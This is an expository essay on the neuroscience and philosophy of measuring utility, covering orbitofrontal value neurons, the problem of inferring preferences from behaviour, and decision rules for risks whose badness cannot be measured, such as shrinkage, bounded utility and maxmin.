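Neuroscientists have looked for a quantity like utility in the brain, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between different juices in varying amounts. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) describes the three groups of neurons they found. One group responded to the value of a particular juice on offer, another to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third to which juice it chose. These responses did not depend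 on where the juices appeared on the screen or how the monkey had to move to get them.

In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) inferred the relative values of juices from monkeys' choices. In one session, a monkey treated one drop of its preferred juice as worth 4.1 drops of the other. On average across 447 responses, firing rates changed almost linearly with the amount of juice on offer.

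These neurons seem to respond to how much a monkey values a juice, as well as to the juice itself. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019), Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz offered monkeys bundles of two juices, and some neurons responded the same way to different bundles that the monkeys liked equally. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the same team found that when monkeys had drunk enough of a juice to value it less, the neurons' responses changed accordingly. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* notes that electrical stimulation of the region can also alter choices.

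This is good evidence that the neurons carry information about preferences, but equal responses to equally good bundles establish only a ranking. A signal proportional to the square of the value would also be equal for equally good bundles, yet it would give very different ratios between good and bad outcomes.

It is also unclear how much choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) found that switching off its inner part did not change rats' choices, and they had earlier found the same for its outer part. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that switching off the outer part severely disrupted mice's choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several other regions with value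 signals that also influence decisions, so an instrument might have to read more than one region.

### One firing rate, many values

Even if neurons represent value, we can't read it from the firing rate alone. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex adjust to the range of values currently on offer, which neuroscientists call range adaptation. In its simplest form, the firing rate is

r = r₀ + a × v/V,

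where v is the value of an offer, V is the largest value in the current range, r₀ is the baseline rate, and a is the most by which the rate can rise. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second at baseline and 25 times at most. A rate of 15 then represents a value of 1 if the best offer is worth 2, and a value of 5 if the best offer is worth 10.

If monkeys simply compared the firing rates for two juices, doubling the largest amount of one juice would halve how much each drop of it counted in their choices. Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by doubling or halving the range of one juice partway through. The number of drops of one juice that the monkeys would trade for a drop of the other should have changed by a factor of two, but it stayed almost exactly the same (the average ratio was 1.006). Their brains must have corrected for the range, perhaps by adjusting the strength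 of connections between neurons. Anyone reading the firing rates from outside has to make the same correction, so they need to know the range.

The correction may be less complete for other decisions. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* links range adaptation to changes in how people weigh possible gains against possible losses. In *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, only about 15% of the neurons recorded in rats adapted this way, so others might keep a more stable scale.

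A fixed linear scale would be impractical for extreme outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe 100,000 times as bad as a headache raised a neuron's firing rate by 50 spikes a second. If the increase were proportional to badness, the headache would raise it by 0.0005 spikes a second, or one extra spike every 33 minutes. A brain that relied on such neurons would hardly notice headaches. It has to use a nonlinear scale, adjust the scale to the range of outcomes, or use different neurons for different parts of the range, and recordings made during headaches don't show which of these happens in a catastrophe. The experiments with monkeys involved only a few drops of juice and twofold changes in range.

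### Is there a value to read?

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally gives options a cardinal value. They accept that people may calculate values when a choice requires it, but think most choices don't. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a traveller can choose the car, without working out what either is worth.

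Hayden and Niv argue that signals correlated with value may have other causes, because valuable options also attract more attention and prompt more vigorous movements. In a 1999 study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Some neurons fire more as value rises and others fire less, while most show no relationship. If an experiment has only a few options, neurons that merely identify the options could appear by chance to track value.

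People can also learn good choices without storing values for them. Hayden and Niv describe a learning program with four possible actions, which yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The program strengthens actions that turn out better than expected, and may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks the third action, which is one of the best, but the weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

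They cite an experiment in which people seem to have learned in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and which of two others brought punishments less often. When later offered the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair but had a clearly lower value.

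Sripada replied in 2026, in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, that even such programs need value while they are learning, because they have to compare rewards on a common scale to determine which actions to strengthen. He makes a similar argument about mental shortcuts, such as choosing a flat by rent alone. Someone using a shortcut may ignore the overall value of each flat, but people learn which shortcuts to use from how well they have worked.

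This is a strong reply to the claim that choice doesn't require value, but it is little help for measuring the value of a catastrophe. If the brain uses value only to learn, there may be no value to measure when a person decides. The brain also can't have learned from the consequences of an outcome the person has never experienced.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, defend an absolute scale for a different reason. People can say how much they like a single item on its own, which requires more than a ranking of options. Their model builds this value from the item's features. In simulations, total activity rose with value even though only about half of the neurons (50% to 66%) did so, which means a mixture of rising and falling neurons is compatible with a value signal. But the correlation between total activity and value was only 0.05 to 0.1, the range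 they found in human recordings. Value therefore explains at most 1% of the variation in total activity, which is far too little for a hedonimeter.

Hayden and Niv describe a harder problem for measurement, which they call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. Researchers identify value neurons by matching firing rates to preferences. To show that these neurons represent value and not just preference, they would need to find a case where the two differ. Recognising such a case would require a measure of value that is independent of preference.

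Some researchers think they have found such a case. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, monkeys chose their favourite juice more often when they saw the two offers one after the other rather than together. Recordings of neurons' firing rates suggested that this bias arose after the monkeys had compared the values, so their choices differed from the values in their neurons. This shows how a theory of the decision process can separate value from preference. But the argument depends on these firing rates measuring value, which is disputed.

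Hayden and Niv propose a direct test of whether the signal is additive. If it is, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, in a combination the monkey has never seen, should produce the same response as one offer of 0.1 ml. They knew of no one who had tried this. A positive result would count against the idea that the neurons merely identify familiar options. But it would not establish a cardinal scale, because any signal that depended only on the total amount of juice would produce the same result.

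An agent may also value outcomes on several scales instead of one. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, imagine a university that has to choose between a better researcher and a better teacher. They think research and teaching have no common measure, so the selectors can compare the candidates on each but can't say how much of one makes up for the other. Their argument doesn't cover gambles, but if they are right about ordinary choices, there may be no single quantity to measure for a disaster that brings pain, bereavement and poverty.

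### Why behaviour can't fill the gap

If we can't read utilities in the brain, we might hope to infer them by observing a person for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even perfect knowledge of her behaviour would not be enough. They describe an agent as a combination of a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill and all her mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

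π = p(R).

The behaviour we see depends on two unknowns, the agent's reward function and its planner. Any reward function can produce that behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For example, the table gives four explanations for why a patient always refuses treatments with a small risk of a terrible outcome.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid the terrible outcome | She picks what is best for her |
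| To suffer the terrible outcome | She picks what is worst for her |
| Nothing at all | She refuses out of fixed habit |
| To perform the act of refusing | She picks the act with the largest immediate reward |

No observation can distinguish between them, because they predict the same behavior from her in every situation. To prove this for the perverse agent in the second row, we define for any planner p an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

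The second explanation is absurd, and scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the sensible explanation into one for its opposite, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

The fixed-habit explanation does even better by this measure. A program for any explanation of the patient's behaviour can also generate that behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn this into a planner that always produces that behaviour, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The fixed-habit explanation is therefore nearly as simple as the simplest possible one. This holds in any programming language in which such steps are short. Someone could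 invent a language that made the sensible explanation very short, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than these empty ones, since it has to specify the size of every human bias. They have no proof, and argue from people's disagreements about what counts as irrational. But the main problem would remain even if the true explanation were among the simplest, because simplicity would still not distinguish it from its opposite.

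### Assumptions that would help

People easily ignore the perverse explanation, so they must be making assumptions about one another that they did not get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The most obvious one is that people are more likely to choose what is better for them. This rules out the perverse agent, but not the patient who wants nothing and acts from habit.

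A stronger assumption, common in research that infers preferences from behaviour, is that people choose well except for random errors. In the usual version, the odds that someone chooses A over B are

e^(β(V_A − V_B)),

where V_A and V_B are the values of the options and β is a positive number that measures how reliably she chooses. This gives a cardinal scale. If we let β be 1, a difference of one unit means she chooses the better option 73% of the time.

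The scale only works for options that are close in value. At a difference of 10 units, she would choose the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and at 20 units about once in 500 million. Nobody can tell from her choices whether a catastrophe is 20 units worse than a headache or 100,000. We can bring the options closer in value by offering only a small chance of the catastrophe, but then we need an assumption about how she treats small probabilities.

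People also make systematic errors, and we mistake these for preferences if we assume that all errors are random. Some researchers specify biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate their size together with the person's preferences. This works when they specify the right biases. Suppose a woman puts up with a headache to avoid a tiny chance of a catastrophe. She may think the catastrophe extremely bad, or she may give small probabilities too much weight, as people often do in a standard gamble. To choose between these explanations, we have to decide which part of her behaviour is a mistake.

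Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and we would have to assume that she reports her values honestly and accurately. Brain recordings could help more. They might show, for example, that she weighs the risk each time, which would count against fixed habit. But some neurons fire more for better options and others fire less, so we would still have to assume which signals stand for good and which for bad.

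### From what is felt to what is preferred

Even with the right assumptions, we would learn only what a person wants, which is not always what feels best to her. The juice experiments measure value through choices, so at best they reveal decision utility. Hayden and Niv note that their argument concerns only "wanting", not "liking". Sripada says the links between value and felt pleasure or pain are complex, and leaves them aside.

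Suppose a woman runs a marathon and a hedonimeter records four miserable hours, yet she signs up for the next one. She may have forgotten how bad it was, in which case her choice is arguably a mistake. Or she may care about finishing for reasons unrelated to how it feels. Better measurements of her memories might show which explanation is correct, but not whether her feelings or her ambitions should count for more.

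Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They apply their sum only where experienced utility is the right standard, which they treat as a separate value judgment, and they don't claim that it is right for every outcome. That standard is doubtful for many catastrophes, since people also care about things they will never feel, such as what happens to their children after they die.

### States the agent has never entered

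Even a perfect measure of everything a person has felt up to now may not show how bad a future catastrophe would feel to her. It would include her dread of the catastrophe, but that dread depends on how she imagines it, and she may imagine it inaccurately. Healthy people, for example, expected life on dialysis to feel much worse than patients reported.

To predict her pain in the catastrophe from her past readings, we would have to extend the link function, which has the same weakness as extending a utility curve fitted to small gambles. Her pain might be proportional to a brain signal up to the highest intensity she has known, then rise much faster than the signal if other processes start at higher intensities.

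The best way to improve these estimates would be to measure the inner states of people who have been through the catastrophe in question. Unlike today's ratings, these measurements wouldn't depend on memory or on how each person uses a scale. But they would need a unit that means the same for everyone. Edgeworth treated the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as equal in all people, but he had no way to check this. We would also have to know that the person whose utility we are estimating would react as the others did. And if the experience changed what she cares about, as Paul argues some experiences do, we couldn't use the measurements to settle whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

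A theory of how brains produce feelings might let us calculate how a new state would feel from a physical description of it. Scientists could test the theory only on states that some person or animal had been in, so its predictions would be least reliable for the worst states. Death may involve no feeling to predict. A hedonimeter, a hypothetical device for measuring pleasure and pain, would stop recording when its wearer died, and the record would not show how much the years she lost should count.

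## How should one decide when the stakes cannot be measured?

Expected utility theory gives no reason to leave an outcome out of the calculation, or to give it less weight, just because nobody can measure how bad it would be. Someone who is unsure how bad it would be can average over the possible values, as Pettigrew proposed for new experiences. If her doubts about its badness are independent of how likely it is, she only needs to multiply this average by the outcome's probability. Being unsure is no reason to lower the average, and it often raises it.

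### The average of a rough estimate

Suppose a woman's middle estimate is that an extreme pain is 100 times as bad as a headache, and she is 90% sure that the true ratio is between 10 and 1,000. If her uncertainty is log-normal, the average ratio is

100 × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle, so σ is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, and the average is about 270. It lies above the middle estimate because a ratio ten times higher adds 900, while a ratio ten times lower takes away only 90.

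If she is instead 90% sure that the ratio is between 1 and 10,000, σ doubles and the average rises to about 5,000. Suppose a treatment would prevent a headache she is otherwise sure to get, but carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of the extreme pain. She should take it only if the average ratio is below 1,000, so she should accept it with the narrower range and refuse it with the wider one.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the pain because its badness is uncertain. But the width of the range is also a guess, and the choice of width changes the result nearly twentyfold. Averaging over several possible widths doesn't help much. A range from 0.1 to 100,000 gives an average of about 680,000, so even a 1% chance that this range is right adds about 6,800 to the total.

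### The average depends on the unit

Suppose an extreme pain is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one. If we count the ordinary pain as 1, the extreme pain averages 505. If we count the extreme pain as 1, the ordinary pain is either 0.1 or 0.001 and averages 0.0505, which makes the extreme pain only about 20 times as bad. Someone who could avoid the ordinary pain by accepting a 1% risk of the extreme one should refuse on the first calculation and accept on the second.

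The same happens with the log-normal estimates:

| 90% range for the ratio | Ratio with the headache as the unit | Ratio with the extreme pain as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1,000 | 270 | 38 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

If we use the extreme pain as the unit, a wider range lowers the ratio. So uncertainty is a reason for more caution only if we use the milder pain as the unit.

Using the headache as the unit means assuming that a headache is equally bad whatever the ratio turns out to be, so all the uncertainty is about the extreme pain. Decision utilities can't support this assumption because their unit is arbitrary, so they don't measure absolute badness. The assumption still seems natural for someone who has had many headaches and never the extreme pain. If utility is instead how bad an experience feels, there may be a fact about which pain to hold constant, but finding it would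 require a hedonimeter with a fixed unit.

### Refusing to estimate

*On expected utility, part 2* argues that anyone who wants to choose consistently cannot avoid assigning a number to the stakes. In its example, a person can take a walk or stay at home to keep deer out of her garden. If the chance of deer is 1%, she acts as if the garden is worth less than 100 walks if she goes, and more than 100 if she stays.

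This shows that she can't avoid the trade-off, but it doesn't give her a number. One choice only sets a minimum for how many walks the garden is worth, and only if she knows the probability of deer. Staying at home fits a 1% chance of deer and a garden worth 150 walks, but also a 10% chance and a garden worth 15. Further choices would narrow the possibilities, but only by making her consistent. The essay accepts that in many cases there is no true utility to find, and that she has to decide how much things matter to her.

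### Shrinking an estimate towards what is usual

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that we should correct a rough estimate by combining it with what we already knew about similar cases. A beer-rating website does this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

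For normal distributions, the correction has a simple formula. Suppose the true values of similar options have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and our estimate x has an error with a standard deviation of e. The corrected estimate is

m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + e²).

With m = 0 and s = 1, an estimate of 10 falls to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10.

Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless he is given a few dollars. If the claimed harm is X and the error is as large as the claim, the corrected value is X/(X² + 1), or just under 1/X, so beyond a certain size a bigger threat deserves less attention.

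An estimate can remain enormous even after a fixed discount for doubt. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* contains a dialogue in which one speaker calculates that an action would save 10^20 years of healthy life. When the other speaker doubts the calculation, the first replies that it must have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, which still leaves an expected 10^15 years.

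However, the formula is severe because of the shape of its prior for the true values. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on Karnofsky's article, agreed that estimates should shrink but denied that the right prior for Pascal's mugging is normal or log-normal. For example, if an estimate of 1,000 has an error of only 100, a normal prior with m = 0 and s = 1 reduces it to 0.1, because that prior makes a true value near 1,000 practically impossible. A power-law prior that starts at 1 and has an exponent of 1.5 reduces it only to about 970.

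The result also depends on the spread of the prior. Suppose the woman thinks that pains of this kind are typically 10 times as bad as a headache, with a 90% range of 1 to 100. If we apply the formula to the logarithms of the ratios, her estimate of 100, with its error range of 1 to 10,000, gets a weight of one fifth. The average ratio then drops from 5,000 to 35. If the range for such pains is instead 0.1 to 1,000, the average drops only to about 220.

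The beer website can calculate its prior from many reviews. GiveWell finds this hard for charities, because it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, other health charities or all charities. It is harder still for extreme pains, because the prior has to come from other extreme pains, which nobody has measured either. The woman also risks correcting her estimate twice. If her range of 1 to 10,000 already reflects everything she knows about similar pains, she has no reason to shrink it again.

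### Choosing what looks best

A related error arises when we compare several estimates and pick the highest. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagine three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever chooses that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

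The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. The figures in the original article were too low, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives these instead:

| Gap between the true values of neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the option with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, that option is still the best bet, though it will probably be worth less than its estimate. The curse affects the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar options and 3 for speculative ones. The shrinkage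 formula then multiplies familiar estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.1, so a speculative option needs an estimate eight times as high to compete.

The same error affects estimates of how serious catastrophes would be. Suppose a government compares twelve equally serious threats, and its estimate of each one's seriousness is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The threat that looks worst will usually seem about 40 times as serious as it is.

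Smith and Winkler's remedy is also Bayesian, so it also needs a prior. With many comparable options, analysts can learn something about the prior from the spread of the estimates, provided they know how large the errors are. But they can't detect an error that all the estimates share, such as one caused by a utility curve that is too steep. The optimizer's curse is also no reason to reduce the estimate for a threat unless someone picked that threat because it looked bad.

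### Which outcomes to imagine

Shrinkage reduces the influence of extreme estimates, but there is also an argument for paying extreme outcomes more attention than their probability seems to deserve. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu start from the fact that people only have time to imagine a few possible outcomes. Someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability will usually miss the rare ones.

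One example is Russian roulette with a six-round revolver, where surviving has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of minus a billion. A person who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability must imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of declining to play. Another example is riding a motorcycle without a helmet, with a one-in-a-million chance of an equally bad disaster. The same person would have to imagine almost 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster at all, even though the risk lowers the expected utility of the ride by 1,000.

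Lieder and colleagues show that to estimate an expected utility from a small sample with as little random variation as possible, she should imagine each outcome o with a frequency proportional to

p(o) × |Δu(o) − E[ΔU]|.

Here p(o) is the probability of the outcome, Δu(o) is the utility it adds or removes, and E[ΔU] is the average of Δu over all outcomes. She then gives the oversampled outcomes less weight when she averages them. In the motorcycle example, about half of the rides she imagines should end in disaster. If she imagines five rides, her chance of overlooking the disaster falls from 99.9995% to 3%.

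The resulting estimate is biased when the sample is small, but Lieder and colleagues think the bias is worth accepting because the estimate varies much less. They use the theory to explain why people remember extreme events more easily and overestimate how often such events happen.

For a gamble with two possible results, the formula always gives each result half of the sample, so a person can follow it without knowing how bad the disaster would be. But she needs that number to average the sample, and Lieder and colleagues assume it. If the disaster were worth minus 100,000 instead of minus a billion, it would lower the expected utility of the ride by only 0.1, and a small pleasure could outweigh it. They also propose that the mind approximates the formula through memory, since more extreme experiences leave stronger traces, but a catastrophe that nobody has lived through leaves no such trace.

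### Putting a limit on utility

If utility has upper and lower limits, a tiny probability can't dominate a decision just because the outcome is enormous. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the philosopher Kosonen explains how such limits prevent fanaticism and what their drawbacks are. She defines fanaticism as the view that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a moderately good outcome for certain. For example, a fanatic prefers a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 lives to saving one life for certain.

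The case for fanaticism is stronger than it sounds. In one of Kosonen's examples, the devil offers a person with one year to live a 0.999 probability of living ten years instead, and immediate death otherwise. He then repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for reducing her chance of getting them by another 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them she is almost certain to die immediately.

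If her utility has an upper limit, she stops trading while her odds are still good. Suppose the utility of living t more years is t/(t + 100), which never reaches 1. She accepts five trades, which give her a 99.5% chance of living 100,000 years, and refuses the sixth. If we replace the 100 in the formula with a million, she stops at a billion years. To escape fanaticism this way, she has to refuse a life ten times longer because of a tiny extra risk, and the point at which she refuses depends on a constant she has to choose.

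A limit on utility causes another problem when utility depends on the total number of happy lives. Suppose we can create one happy life for certain or take a 1% chance of creating 101. Someone whose utility levels off quickly prefers the certain life. Now suppose a distant planet that we can't affect contains no happy lives if our gamble would succeed, which has a 1% chance, and otherwise contains between 1 and 100, each number with a probability of 0.99%. The table gives the probabilities for the total on both planets.

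| Total number of happy lives | If we create one life for certain | If we gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The gamble is now better for anyone who prefers more happy lives to fewer, whatever the shape of her utility function. Her uncertainty about a planet she can't affect has reversed her choice. This is a serious objection to a limit on the total value of the world, but a weaker objection to a limit on how bad a single person's pain can be.

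Rejecting a limit on utility also causes problems. Kosonen describes a game in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and n tosses create 2^n happy lives. Without a limit, the game is better than any result it can produce. A fanatic who has played a slightly better version will therefore pay $100 to exchange her result, whatever it is, for a new game. Foreseeing this, she will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, although she could have kept her result for free. Kosonen notes that it is debatable how much we can learn about finite cases from such infinite ones.

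The practical difficulty is deciding where to set the limit. This table shows the average ratio for the woman who is 90% sure that the extreme pain is between 1 and 10,000 times as bad as a headache. To calculate it, we treat every ratio above the limit as equal to the limit.

| Highest ratio allowed | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 million | 4,000 |
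| No limit | 5,000 |

With the lowest limit, she should take the treatment that carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, and with all the others she should refuse it.

### Acting only when all utility functions agree

A more modest rule is to draw a conclusion only when every plausible utility function supports it. The weakest version of this rule requires only a ranking of outcomes. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it has at least as high a chance of leading to something at least that good, and for some outcome it has a higher chance. The dominant option then has a higher expected utility on every function that respects the ranking. Kosonen discusses the view that rationality requires only that choices respect stochastic dominance.

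The dominance rule rarely settles a choice between a mild harm and a small risk of a terrible one. A patient who takes the risky treatment is more likely to avoid all harm but more likely to suffer the terrible outcome, so neither option dominates. This is true whether the risk is 1 in a billion or 1 in 2.

For the rule to decide more cases, she has to exclude some utility functions. Her earlier range of 100 to 100,000 headaches left only risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 undecided. If she widens the range to between 10 and a million, risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 are undecided. The rule therefore depends on the ends of her range, which she knows least about. She still has to choose when a risk is undecided, and treating refusal as the default would favour one side without a reason.

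Uncertainty about other parts of the patient's life can help her decide. Kosonen cites a result that an option with higher expected utility will dominate if there is enough background uncertainty, as in the example of the distant planet. This happens less readily when the advantage comes from a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. But to use the result, she would have to rank whole combinations of outcomes, such as a headache in a good year against no headache in a bad one, which requires much of the information she lacks.

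### Rules for unknown probabilities

Economists have developed other rules for deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities. *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2014) compares several of them. Suppose a town can build no flood wall, a low one or a high one. The table gives the total loss in millions of dollars, including the cost of the wall.

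| | No flood | Moderate flood | Severe flood | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 50 | 300 | 180 |
| Low wall | 20 | 20 | 150 | 30 |
| High wall | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The maxmin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case, which is the high wall. A variant called α-maxmin takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best cases, with a weight of α on the worst. It favours no wall if α is below 0.12, the high wall if α is above 0.77, and the low wall in between. Minmax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the low wall. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option for the same flood.

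None of these rules uses probabilities, but most of them depend on how bad a severe flood would be. If the town decides that the harm from a severe flood should count double, the low wall's largest regret rises to 160, and minmax regret picks the high wall. Heal and Millner write that α-maxmin needs only a ranking of outcomes, but this is true only when α is 0 or 1. Any other α produces an average, which depends on the sizes of the losses.

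Maxmin needs only a ranking, but it would recommend the high wall even if the chance of a severe flood were one in a billion. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the legal scholar Farber (2022) calls maxmin a blunt tool when precautions are expensive. He prefers α-maxmin for government agencies because officials using it answer three simple questions: what is the best case plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic should they be? This makes the value judgements visible, but officials must still judge probabilities to decide which cases are plausible enough.

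Other rules use several probability distributions, such as those from competing climate models. Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their lowest expected utility under any of the distributions, so a single pessimistic model can determine the decision. The smooth ambiguity model gives each distribution a weight and adds an aversion to disagreement between them, but someone has to choose the weights. A third approach starts from a best guess and penalizes distributions far from it, which is reasonable only if one model is clearly better than the rest. Heal and Millner report that ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of emission cuts, though in simulations with Nordhaus's climate model it increased the benefits of cutting emissions.

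We could try to adapt these rules to unknown utilities by replacing the set of distributions with a set of utility functions. But the choice of unit again causes trouble, because the same worst-case rule can lead to opposite choices from the same preferences. For example, treatment exposes the patient to a 1 in 10,000 risk of an outcome between 100 and 100,000 times as bad as a headache. If the headache is the unit, the expected harm is at most 10 from treatment and 1 from refusing it, so a cautious patient refuses. If the terrible outcome is the unit, the expected harm is always 0.0001 from treatment and up to 0.01 from refusing it, so she accepts.

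Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organization RAND, is easier to adapt. As Farber describes it, analysts run a computer model with hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, look for the conditions under which a plan fails, then revise the plan and repeat the process. They could vary how bad each outcome is in the same way as they vary the height of a flood. The town might learn, for example, that raising the low wall slightly makes it a good choice for nearly all plausible values. If no such plan exists, the method shows which value judgement the decision depends on, but the town still has to make that judgement. Farber adds that decision scientists have not yet agreed on how to handle uncertain catastrophes.

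### Judging how bad a disaster would be

In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, the philosopher Broome (2013) argues that such judgements are unavoidable. It makes sense to buy a fire extinguisher even though a fire is unlikely, because a fire would be so bad. An unlikely disaster can likewise matter more than anything that is likely to happen, so climate scientists who concentrate on the most likely warming may be leaving out the most important part. Whether they are depends on how bad the disaster would be, which climate science cannot determine.

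Broome rejects the idea, which he attributes to Weitzman, that the badness of a climate catastrophe has no limit, because anything that happens to a finite species on a finite planet can be only finitely bad. He expects the climate change that is already likely to kill tens of millions of people. A catastrophe that would kill billions, with a probability of 1 in 100, also has an expected death toll in the tens of millions, so deaths alone don't make it the main concern. This conclusion depends on his illustrative probability. At 1 in 10, the expected deaths would be in the hundreds of millions.

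Counting people who would never be born changes the comparison completely. Broome estimates that extinction within the next few thousand years would prevent at least tens of trillions of people from existing. With the same probability of 1 in 100, their absence would matter as much as the deaths from likely climate change even if each missing life counted for only one ten-thousandth of a death. If each counted for a tenth, the unlikely catastrophe would matter about a thousand times as much.

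Yet many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. If they are right, the missing lives count for nothing. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and says that anyone who holds it must explain why extinction would be bad. He leaves open how much the missing lives should count, which he considers a question for moral philosophy.
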